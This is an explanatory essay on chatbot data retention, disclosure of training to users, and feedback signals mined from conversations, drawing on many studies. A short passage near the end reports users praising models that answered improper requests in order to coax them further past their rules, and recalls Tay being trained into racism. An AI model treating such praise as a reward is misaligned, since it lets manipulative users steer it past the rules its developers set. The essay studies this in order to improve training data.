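Users are more candid when they believe their chats will be deleted soon, whether or not the company deletes them. A company that deletes chats after a week without telling anyone therefore loses the data and gains no candour. One that secretly keeps chats it promised to delete gets candid data until someone finds out, and after that users will find even its honest promises hard to believe.

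Many users probably don't know the retention terms. Christakis cites a UK study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. A shorter retention period that appears only on a help page will therefore do little to make users more candid.

### Photographs that disappear

The strongest experiments on permanence used selfies. In *Temporary sharing prompts unrestrained disclosures that leave lasting negative impressions* (2017), Hofstetter, Rüppell and John asked 296 people on a university campus to take a selfie for display on campus screens and a public Facebook page. Two research assistants alternated between two scripts, one of which added, truthfully, that the photo would stay up for only an hour.

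With the time limit, 70% of people took a selfie, compared with 58% without it. Of everyone the assistants approached, 52% took an uninhibited photo with the limit and 15% without it. Most of these photos showed a hand gesture, and some showed a silly face.

Alternating scripts is weaker than random assignment, because the assistants could have influenced who heard which script. A second experiment, run online with 428 Americans, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to be told that their photo would be available either temporarily or permanently. About three quarters of each group shared a photo, but 45% of the temporary group took an uninhibited one, compared with 30% of the permanent group. Lower concern about privacy explained part of the difference.

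Both experiments measured the effect of what people were told about retention. They are good evidence that a believable promise of deletion changes behaviour, but people who take less inhibited selfies won't necessarily give more candid answers. Everyone knew that other people would see the photo, so those who pulled a face may have been performing for them. A temporary chat might similarly attract more honest questions about drinking, more jokes, or both.

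Hofstetter and colleagues also found that viewers thought worse of people in uninhibited photos even when they knew the photos were temporary. In another experiment, viewers still thought worse of the person when giving ratings from memory a day or two later. Similarly, deleting a chat after 30 days doesn't undo the embarrassment if a colleague reads it on the second day, so a short retention period can't replace limits on who may read the chat.

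Research on disappearing posts is weaker. *Ephemerality in Social Media* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 390 users of WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with a social feed. The 263 who let contacts see their posts only for a limited time posted more often and used privacy settings more than the other 127. This doesn't show that the limit encouraged them to post, since people who post a lot have more old posts to hide. Posts past the limit also stay visible to their author, so the survey isn't evidence about what people do when a company deletes its copy.

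### Reading and searching after June 2013

In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from internet companies. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney examined whether the news changed what people read on Wikipedia. The study covered 48 English articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. These articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

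Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them in June 2013. Views fell immediately by about 30%. Penney also had 415 people rate the subjects to check that people considered them sensitive. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that views fell more for the subjects that raters found especially private.

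The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review of Penney's study, points out that the study counted only desktop views, which were declining as people switched to phones. Penney ran the same analysis on all Wikipedia articles to rule out a general trend, but news events could still distort the result. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably led people to read articles about terrorism, which would raise the end of the trend line for the months before June and make the drop in June look larger than it was.

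Marthews and Tucker had earlier used a similar approach for Google searches and found that searches for sensitive terms fell by 5%, according to The Signpost. The two studies measured different things, so the difference between 5% and 30% isn't very informative. Neither study could follow individuals, so a few people may have stopped completely or many may have cut back slightly.

The surveillance had begun years before June 2013, so these studies measure the effect of learning about it. They also concern a government, which most people have more reason to fear than a company that stores chats to improve a product. They are relevant to feedback mainly because people reacted by not looking things up. If chatbot users do the same, the logs won't show the questions they didn't ask. The effect could be larger for chats because, as Christakis argues, a conversation can reveal a person's fears,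 family and finances, whereas a search reveals a topic.

### A speech aid that stored every word

The evidence closest to a chat log comes from one person, Tobias Weinberg, who has a speech impairment and uses his phone to type what he wants to say. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how he stored everything he typed in face-to-face conversations for seven months to train a model that would suggest his next words.

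Within two weeks he noticed that he was censoring himself. He avoided swearing, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain to a friend about a neighbour, because he didn't want a record of what he said. He also held back some jokes with close friends because he didn't want the model to learn them.

The log contained 19,764 messages, of which a software filter later removed 269 as possibly offensive. Nobody can count the remarks that he decided not to type, so a developer who saw only the log might conclude that he rarely swore.

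Weinberg correctly believed that his words were being stored. But storage, training and taking part in a study all began at the same time, so the diary can't separate their effects. He was both the researcher and the only participant, so the study can't show how common his reaction is. It also doesn't help a developer choose between retention periods of 72 hours and 30 days.

### When a promise to delete fails

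In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the output as possible evidence. The order covered consumers' temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under the order ended on 26 September 2025.

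Someone who opened a temporary chat in late May would have expected it to be deleted by the end of June, but had no way to make that happen. The order required OpenAI to store these chats, not to train on them, so OpenAI could still keep its promise about training even though it couldn't keep the one about deletion. Its current terms still make an exception for legal obligations. A notice beside the temporary chat button could mention this exception. Some users might then be slightly less open, but the promise would be harder to break.

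Stored chats can also change owners. Character.AI, a service for talking to AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In November, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). User data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

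A short retention period limits what a buyer can get. If people chat at a steady rate, a company that keeps everything for 30 days holds about a sixtieth as much as one that keeps everything for five years. A short period gives less protection against a court order that stops deletion than it does against a buyer. A company that never stored the text would have nothing to hand over in either case.

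Deleting a record also doesn't delete copies held by other companies. The Decision Lab's *Chatbot Privacy* (2026) describes a study in which Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded the web traffic. Seventeen shared data with at least one other company, and three sent readable pieces of the conversation to a Microsoft tool that replays what users did on a page. Private modes, where available, stopped all the sharing of content and identity that the researchers could observe. The test captured only what the web page sent, so it couldn't detect data that a chatbot company's servers passed on later.

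### Learning without a stored transcript

A developer can still learn from chats it doesn't keep. Before deletion, software could label each one with its topic and whether the user seemed satisfied, then report totals only for large groups. Without reading any of the chats, staff might learn that 40% of people who asked about drinking had to rephrase their question.

These totals would help the developer decide what to improve, but it couldn't train a reward model on them, and they wouldn't show problems that affect only a few people. The developer would also have trouble checking the labels without reading some chats. Summaries aren't necessarily anonymous. Christakis describes a system at Anthropic that summarises each account's conversations. The summary helps to detect organised abuse because it is tied to a particular account.

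Google creates anonymised data from Gemini chats to improve its services, and users can't prevent this through their activity settings. A company that relies on such data should explain this next to its privacy promise, since some users would be surprised that it uses their chats at all.

The developer could also collect ratings without the text, recording only a broad topic and the model version with each rating. It could then compare versions, but would need about 3,500 ratings of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 70% to 73% with a standard test. It might learn that a new version gives worse advice about drinking, but not what was wrong with the advice. To find out, it could invite users to describe the problem in their own words, which would let them leave out personal details.

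Users could also decide what to share after the conversation, which is easier because they then know what it contains. OpenAI lets people save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular one under their usual training setting, but Anthropic doesn't let users convert an incognito chat. Saved chats keep their full text, but people will tend to save the useful ones and leave out the embarrassing ones. A separate button for donating a single exchange would be clearer, because someone who wants to keep a recipe may not want to contribute to training.

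Learning on the user's device preserves more of the signal. In federated learning, the developer sends a model to many phones. Each phone compares the model's prediction with its user's choice, calculates how the model should change, and sends back only that change. The developer then averages the changes. In the contract example, the phone would calculate the change from its own copy of the two summaries, and neither the summaries nor the contract would leave the phone.

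However, the developer can't inspect the examples, so it's harder to find votes that were jokes or careless clicks. The changes can also reveal something about the text that produced them, so the phone may need to add noise, as in randomised response.

Phones also limit the size of the model. Weinberg and colleagues tried models small enough to run on a device, but found that their suggestions were often generic, and one became much less coherent after training. They chose a larger model and uploaded the filtered messages to OpenAI's servers. Predicting a rating may be easier than imitating how someone talks, so small models could work better for feedback than they did for suggestions.

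Users would still have some reason to censor themselves if the model learned on their device. Weinberg worried that the model would repeat what it had learned, and the model sometimes did suggest intimate details at inappropriate moments. A model that averages changes from millions of people is less likely to do this than one trained on a single person, but users would need to understand and believe that.

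Christakis proposes a Sealed Mode for conversations whose exposure would do the most harm, starting with health. Temporary chats carry nothing over to later conversations, which is a drawback for someone with a long illness. If the user agreed, Sealed Mode could store their conditions, medicines and allergies in a profile that the company couldn't use anywhere else. The company wouldn't show adverts in these chats, train on them outside narrow safety exceptions, or select them at random for quality checks.

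Software would still look for emergencies such as threats of suicide. Staff could read a chat only if it met strict criteria, and the system would record each time they did. Encryption or confidential computing would enforce these limits where possible, so users wouldn't have to rely only on the company's word. The mode would answer only questions about health and wellbeing, to discourage people from using it to hide abuse.

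Christakis acknowledges that the proposal needs testing. The company would get almost no training signal, though it could still count emergencies and collect ratings without the text. A button marked "sealed" might also remind people that ordinary chats aren't sealed, and make them more guarded in those chats. The company would then depend more on volunteers who let it read their chats to improve its answers about health, and those volunteers are probably the people with the least to hide.

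## Telling users that their behaviour trains the model

Tobias Weinberg avoided telling close friends some jokes because he didn't want his speech model to learn them. He was worried about how the model would change, so a smaller audience or a shorter retention period wouldn't have helped. Chatbot users who know that a model learns from them may likewise consider the effect on the next version when they write messages and rate responses. A company can prevent this by not telling them, but some users would object to the training if they knew about it.

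### Paying to teach an AI fairness

The most direct experiments on this use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, giving up money to refuse an unfair deal.

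In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half of them from an AI and half from other people. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the team counted $3 or less as unfair. They told a randomly chosen group that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" on every round. The control group heard nothing about training.

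A second experiment added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. The last column below shows the published test statistics converted into approximate standard deviations.

| Who would face the trained AI | People in training group | People in control group | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 110 | 103 | 0.36 |
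| The participant (second experiment) | 127 | 101 | 0.62 |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 107 | 101 | 0.69 |

People rejected unfair offers about as often to benefit strangers as to benefit themselves, so the hope of getting better offers later can't fully explain the rejections. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, results were similar when nobody in the study would meet the AI afterwards.

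Participants gave up little money when they rejected an offer. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round came up, or about 0.6 cents on average. The webcam picture may also have made people feel watched, and some of the effect could come from that feeling rather than from the thought of training an AI.

### Whether people think it through

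*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When the researchers invited participants back and told them their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one earlier kept up the changed behaviour.

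Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. Some participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or doubted that the training had stopped. If any of these explanations is right, chatbot users who turn off training might not immediately return to rating as they did before they knew about the training.

The 2024 study didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool told WashU that they might not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

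*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this in three experiments by changing the AI's role. The AI would now learn to respond to proposals that the participants, or other people, would make in a later session. Participants would earn the most by accepting every offer, which pays immediately and teaches the AI to accept low offers later. They still rejected unfair offers, and the team concluded that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

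The result is good evidence that people weren't calculating selfishly, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating at all. Someone could think carefully, decide that an AI should refuse unfair deals, and reject the offer for that reason. To test whether people deliberated, researchers could give them more time or ask them to explain the lesson they wanted to teach.

### Agreeing without reading

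Companies usually tell people about training in a consent form or a policy, which many people don't read. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) varied whether participants could opt into training and whether they could read about how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

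A second experiment compared short and detailed explanations. People spent about as long reading each, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount. A company therefore has little reason to expect a longer notice to inform users better.

People chose whether to read the information, so those who read it may already have cared more about fairness. But in the 2023 experiments the team assigned people at random and showed the message on every round, and behaviour changed there too. Together, the studies suggest that noticing the information affects behaviour, though the gap between readers and non-readers probably overstates the effect.

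A notice that only some users read could produce uneven preference data. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of flattering replies if they haven't read the notice and 60% if they have. If one rater in ten has read it and everyone rates equally often, the overall share falls only to 78%, and the company might conclude that the notice had no important effect. But users who have read it may rate more often. If they supply 40% of the ratings, the share falls to 72%, and the reward model is trained on ratings from two groups that judge replies by somewhat different criteria.

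Steering the AI is easier in a chat than in the game, because rejecting an offer costs money and an insincere thumbs-down is free. But a chatbot user is one of millions and may doubt that a single click matters, and most chats don't raise a question of fairness. The experiments are good evidence that people can change their behaviour when they know an AI will learn from it, but they don't show how many chat ratings will change, or in which direction.

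### Distortion or a considered view?

The changed behaviour is a distortion by the test for sincere intent, which sets aside any wish to affect training. If people who would normally take $3 refused it to teach an AI, an AI trained on their refusals would overestimate how often people turn down low offers. A user might also find a blunt summary useful but click thumbs-down because they think the chatbot should be gentler with other people. The reward model would then learn to treat a summary that helped the user as unhelpful.

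However, people can sincerely make one choice for themselves and a different one about how a system should treat everyone. A voter may support a tax that they would never pay voluntarily. Participants in the ultimatum game gave up a little money so that strangers would get fairer offers. If a developer wants to know how an AI ought to treat people, the choices people make with others in mind may be better evidence than what they accept when only their own money is involved.

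On this view, telling people about training could even correct some bad feedback. Some users who liked the flattering GPT-4o might have rated it lower if they had considered whether it should talk that way to a friend of theirs in a crisis. This is speculative, since the experiments involved small sums of money, not flattery.

There is only fairly weak evidence that the new behaviour is a considered judgment. Participants kept it up after the training stopped, when they no longer had anything to teach the AI. Those in the 2023 experiments also didn't know how the AI would learn. A rejected $3 offer could teach an AI to be fair, or to look for the smallest offer that people will accept. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would become more punitive if they knew the AI was trying to maximise its own reward.

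The mention of training seems most likely to have brought out a norm of fairness that people really hold, without much thought about how the AI would use what it learned. That norm is worth learning about, but a developer shouldn't have to infer it from a thumbs-down. It would be clearer to ask "Did this reply help you?" after a chat and, separately and less often, "Should the assistant answer other people this way?" Developers could use the first answer to train a model to be useful and the second to inform the rules it should follow.

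The second question has its own problems because people disagree about what is fair, and some want to teach a model bad behaviour. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its Twitter chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launching it, after users deliberately trained it to be racist.

### When people withdraw their work

Some people contribute less when their work is used to train AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) examines Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures that anyone can use for free. In August 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photos for commercial use, including AI training. The researchers compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work wasn't.

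Photographers in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer photos a month. The reduction was almost twice as large among people with several photos in the dataset as among those with one. Professionals and more successful photographers also reacted more strongly. The same people didn't change how much they posted on Instagram, so they hadn't simply lost interest in photography. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI research would have halved the rate at which new photos were uploaded.

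Unsplash used photos that its editors had already selected as special, so the photographers in the dataset were probably more successful than average. It also released data on its whole collection for non-commercial research, so the comparison group wasn't entirely free of AI use.

The result applies only partly to chats. Photographers may fear that an AI trained on their pictures will compete with them, but someone who asks for a summary of a contract isn't selling work that the AI could compete with. Novelists who paste in drafts and programmers who paste in code are closer to the photographers' position. However, they would lose the chatbot's help if they left, so they have more reason to turn off training and stay.

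Some people recommend opting out for reasons other than privacy. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, a 2026 blog post, advises readers to opt out by default to gain leverage over AI companies. The people missing from a developer's training data may therefore include more than those with embarrassing questions.

### What the main developers do by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Until September 2025, Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who opted in. Amazon's written policies didn't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface.

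The review found that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI let users opt out of training, while Meta and Amazon offered no clear way to do so. It was inconsistent about Google, whose 2026 terms do let Gemini users turn training off. At Google, OpenAI and X, rating a reply can allow the company to train on that conversation even if the user has opted out, perhaps without the user realising it.

Business customers generally get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on organisations' chats unless they opt in. King and colleagues object that this gives businesses more privacy than the public, and they want lawmakers to make training on consumers' chats opt-in as well.

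Most people leave defaults alone, so a company that trains on users' data unless they object gets far more data than one that asks first, and that data is probably more representative. But users who never opened the settings haven't clearly agreed. Most participants in the 2026 experiment did opt in, which is mildly encouraging, although the data was only their bargaining choices, which are less sensitive than chats about health.

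People care whether they're told how their chats are used, but telling them doesn't make them comfortable with it. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 scenarios each in which someone shared their conversations. They randomly varied details such as who received the chats, why, and whether the user had known. Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100.

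The average was only 37.6. Scenarios scored about 4 points lower when the user didn't know about the collection than when the company had asked in advance. Scores did not detectably differ between informing people and asking them, and the estimate is precise enough that any real difference is probably under two points. Whether the purpose was training AI, advertising or fighting terrorism also made no detectable difference.

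Permission may still be important despite these results. Participants rated short descriptions in which seven details varied, and many scenarios involved outsiders such as insurers and government agencies. Someone deciding about their own chats might care much more about having a choice. The low scores suggest, though, that a company can't treat a notice as proof that users approve.

### Why silence doesn't give natural behaviour

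A developer that doesn't tell users about training, so that they won't change their behaviour, is using the data of anyone who would have refused. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes "the reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw their data from training if they had enough information and a real choice. One interviewee felt informed when they first agreed but later had no way to withdraw in some contexts. The study can't show how common reluctant contributors are, partly because its well-informed interviewees were often describing what others would want.

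Treiman and colleagues point out that privacy rules increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and get explicit consent.

Saying nothing may not even produce natural behaviour, because many users are already suspicious. When Tran and colleagues asked people whether their chats with bots like ChatGPT would stay private, the average agreement was 40 out of 100. A company that says nothing therefore has some users who suspect that someone will use their chats and others who have never thought about it, and it can't tell which are which. News coverage could also suddenly change the proportions.

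The 2026 experiment suggests that a company could exploit ignorance by publishing a notice that few people will read. People who opt in without reading behave like the uninformed, so the company would collect both their consent and their ordinary behaviour. Existing policies come close to this, whatever the intention. King and colleagues needed at least six separate documents to work out OpenAI's practices. Consent obtained this way may be legally sufficient, but it is very weak evidence of what users would have accepted if they had been informed.

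The company could instead estimate honestly, if roughly, how much users' ratings change when they know that the ratings train the model. It could choose some new users at random, promise prominently not to train on their chats or ratings, and keep the promise. With their permission, it could then compare their ratings, in aggregate, with those of users who know that their ratings train the model. The users should be new because people who had once trained an AI kept behaving differently after the training ended.

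### When to tell users, and in what words

A company can tell users about training when they sign up, during a chat, or when they rate a reply. The experiments above didn't randomly vary the timing, so comparing these options requires some guesswork.

Sign-up is the natural time to ask for permission, because the company hasn't yet collected anything. The question should stand alone, with neither answer selected in advance. But people signing up want to start using the chatbot, and many will agree without reading. Even those who read the notice may have forgotten it by the time they ask the chatbot about their drinking six months later. A notice at sign-up will probably affect ratings the least, partly because it leaves users less informed than a notice at any other time.

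A notice can appear in the chat when the information matters. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and tested it with ten computer science students. If a message contained a name, address, phone number or similar detail, a panel opened before the message was sent. Users could replace the detail, read answers to common questions, or go directly to the setting that turns off training.

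The panel solves a real problem, since Hadi Nezhad and colleagues cite research in which many users didn't know this setting existed. Ten students are too few to estimate how the panel would affect a broad population. The panel also looked for identifying details, so it would catch a date of birth but miss "I drink a bottle of wine every night". Software that caught the message about drinking would have to judge what is embarrassing, and a warning at that moment might stop the user from asking for help. A small, constant label showing whether the chat can be used for training would be less alarming, though people may stop noticing it.

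Users most need a notice when they rate a response, because the click can override an earlier opt-out. A notice at that moment is also most likely to change their rating. The closest comparison is the ultimatum game in which people saw a reminder every round, and they did change their choices.

Asking for the rating before showing the reminder could reduce this conflict. The user would first answer whether the reply helped, with nothing leaving the device. The interface would then show what the company wants to collect and let the user send the rating with the chat, send the rating alone, or cancel. The user would still know what they were sharing before they sent anything. Regular raters will learn what comes next, so the benefit may fade. The company should also count cancellations, since people who cancel may have had different experiences from those who continue.

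Wording can also affect what people think they are rating. In 2025, OpenAI labelled its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise for making people feel guilty about refusing. The label might also encourage users to rate on behalf of everyone, which is close to the condition in which participants trained an AI for strangers and rejected more unfair offers.

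A more neutral notice might be: "If you send this, we may use the chat and your rating to train future models. Staff may read them." The question above it should be about the user's own experience, for example, "Did this reply do what you needed?" Detailed explanations worked no better than brief ones in the 2026 experiment, so further information can go behind a link.

The company should also record which version of the notice each rater saw. Otherwise, if it rewrites the notice the same week it releases a new model, it can't tell whether thumbs-ups fell because the replies got worse or because users had just learned that their ratings train the model.

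## Choosing between rating buttons and feedback found in the conversation

A notice beside the rating buttons matters only to people who use them, and few do. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions from a popular Chinese assistant whose users had agreed to share their logs. The sessions contained 65 clicks on the dislike button, or about one for every 600 sessions. They also contained 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, which may indicate dissatisfaction.

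People who use a chatbot for work rarely click rating buttons either. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Software that checked their next message for satisfaction or frustration detected one or the other in about 8% of turns, mostly frustration.

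Users have more reason to type "you left out the termination clause" than to click a rating button, because the correction may get them a better summary and the click does little for them. The interface can make this kind of feedback easier to give. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and sorted the obstacles to giving feedback into four groups, which were common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface with six aids to address them. In a test with 20 people, it drew more frequent and better feedback than ChatGPT did, but the test was too small to show how large the improvement would be in ordinary use.

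Satisfied users leave the least feedback in a conversation. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because people often end the conversation once they have what they want. Developers who rely on what users write will therefore underestimate how satisfied users are, unless they also give some weight to users who said nothing.

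### Guessing dissatisfaction from behaviour

Hong and colleagues worked out rules for detecting unhappy users by studying the turns around clicks on the dislike button:

- Skimming: the next message arrives within 30 seconds, and in less than 0.15 seconds for each character of the reply.
- Complaining or dismissing: the message matches a fixed list of dissatisfied phrases.
- Repeating or rephrasing: the message shares much of its wording with the previous request.

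A language model then checks the matches. The skimming rule's 30-second limit is the stricter condition for any reply longer than 200 characters, and replies in the benchmark averaged about 800. Someone who asks for a phone number, finds it in the first line and moves on would be misclassified as dissatisfied unless the language model's check corrected the error.

A repeated request is even harder to interpret. Suppose the user with the contract asks for a summary twice. The first summary may have been bad, but the user may also have pasted in a different contract, wanted another version to compare, or lost the connection. It's hard to separate these cases by comparing the wording of the two requests, since a request about a second contract may use exactly the same instructions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour is ambiguous, noting that a user who shares a reply may like it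 or may be about to complain about it.

Even if only one repeated request in ten expressed dissatisfaction, the sample would contain about 1,000 real complaints, compared with 65 clicks. But if every repeated request were labelled as a complaint, nine in ten of the labels would be wrong, and a reward model trained on them would learn to penalise replies that people were happy with.

The tone of a message can mislead too. The software that Nam and colleagues used often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so they added a step to remove the error text and classify only what the user had written. After that, its labels matched human readers' labels in 75% of sampled turns. It did better on negative messages (85%) than on positive ones (69%). Even a correct label, like a rating, reflects only how the user saw the reply, which may contain a bug the user hasn't noticed.

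One way to reduce these errors is to skip unclear reactions. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model scores a reaction only if it first classifies it as a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort count as unclear. This discards a lot of data, but for a company with millions of conversations, that is less of a problem than a high error rate.

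People also find it hard to tell from a conversation whether the user was satisfied. Hong and colleagues asked three experienced customer-service workers to judge 50 replies each, and their judgments matched the users' feedback 66% to 74% of the time. The most accurate of 26 general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75% of the time but identified only 61.5% of the replies that users disliked. A reward model trained on about 17,000 button ratings from the same assistant identified 72.4%. Button ratings are rare, but they can be used to train a model to judge conversations that users didn't rate.

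### Extracting feedback from what users write

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for explicit comments on the previous reply. One of them read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and left out those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all:

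| Category | In the contract example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "Summarise the contract, including how it ends" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure I can't leave early?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, the notice period is three months" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thanks, that's what I needed" | 9 |

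To automate this, they gave a language model each conversation and a description of the five categories. The model had to quote any feedback and name its category. A script then discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages.

On the hand-labelled conversations, the model found 58 of the 101 cases of feedback but also flagged 76 other passages, so its precision (the share of flagged passages that were right) was 43%. Some of the errors were debatable, and the model never confused praise with criticism. It extracted 173,859 examples from the whole dataset. If its precision was the same there, a human reader would call about 75,000 of them feedback.

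The team then trained three small models on 8,448 replies that users had apparently praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the originals had learned only to predict text, so training on almost any chats might have improved them. When the team trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats, it beat the original in 75% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 78% for the version trained on praised replies. The gap was 4 and 6 points with two other automatic judges. Further training that used criticism as well as praise added between 1 and 4 points. Selecting replies by feedback helped, but most of the improvement came simply from training on chats.

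### Labelling every message

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same five categories but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of which they later dropped, and 34 from WildChat. The table gives the number of messages that contained feedback:

| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
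| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Feedback was more common later in the conversation, and most of it was negative. One would expect this if satisfied people leave and dissatisfied people keep trying. A system that uses only the second message would miss much of the feedback, and one that counts every message equally would give a lot of weight to a few long, unhappy conversations.

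The users in the two collections also had different goals. LMSYS visitors came largely to evaluate models, and their requests were shorter and more often ill-defined. WildChat users mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, and they gave feedback more evenly throughout the conversation. This may be because someone who needs a cover letter has to keep correcting the draft, while a tester can stop once the model has failed.

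These counts are far above the usual rate. The LMSYS sample contained only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, and the WildChat sample was small. Other studies of WildChat reported much lower figures. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found at least one in 12.8% of multi-turn conversations. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classed 17% of follow-up messages as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral.

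Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues first treated relevant follow-up questions as neutral and later counted some as positive, because such questions suggest that the user is engaged. A question like "Can I leave early?" could therefore count for or against the same summary, depending on who trains the reward model.

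Detecting feedback in whole conversations is also difficult. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with improved instructions. It recognised 69% of the feedback in short excerpts that always ended in feedback, but only 36% in whole conversations, where 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Feedback was so common in these conversations that flagging every message would have done at least as well on both measures. The team's larger comparisons rely on this detector, so small differences in them may not be reliable.

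### Praise for breaking the rules

In one of those comparisons, Liu and colleagues used software to score the toxicity of 3,000 prompts from each collection: 1,000 that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to criticism and 1,000 chosen at random. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The team read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests it could have refused.

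In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the prompts whose replies drew praise were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and users praised it to encourage it to go further. This praise was meant to steer the next reply, so it isn't good evidence that the user valued the last one. Other praise for rule-breaking may have been sincere, but like the thumbs-down from the user who wanted to spy on a partner, it shouldn't guide training.

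In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because people were thanking the model for solving a specific and difficult problem. Praise may therefore be good evidence on a site where people come to get work done, but poor evidence on one where they come to test limits.

The difference in toxicity was small, so it doesn't show that most praise follows improper requests. Refusals don't explain most criticism, because they made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before praise as before criticism.

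### Mixed results from training

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the content of a complaint could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations in which the user had criticised a reply, and had GPT-4o-mini write a better one. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the criticised reply and the complaint. They trained two small models on the new replies, and compared them with models trained on rewritten replies from random conversations. These are the results for WildChat:

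| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations, rewritten | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised replies, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised replies, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

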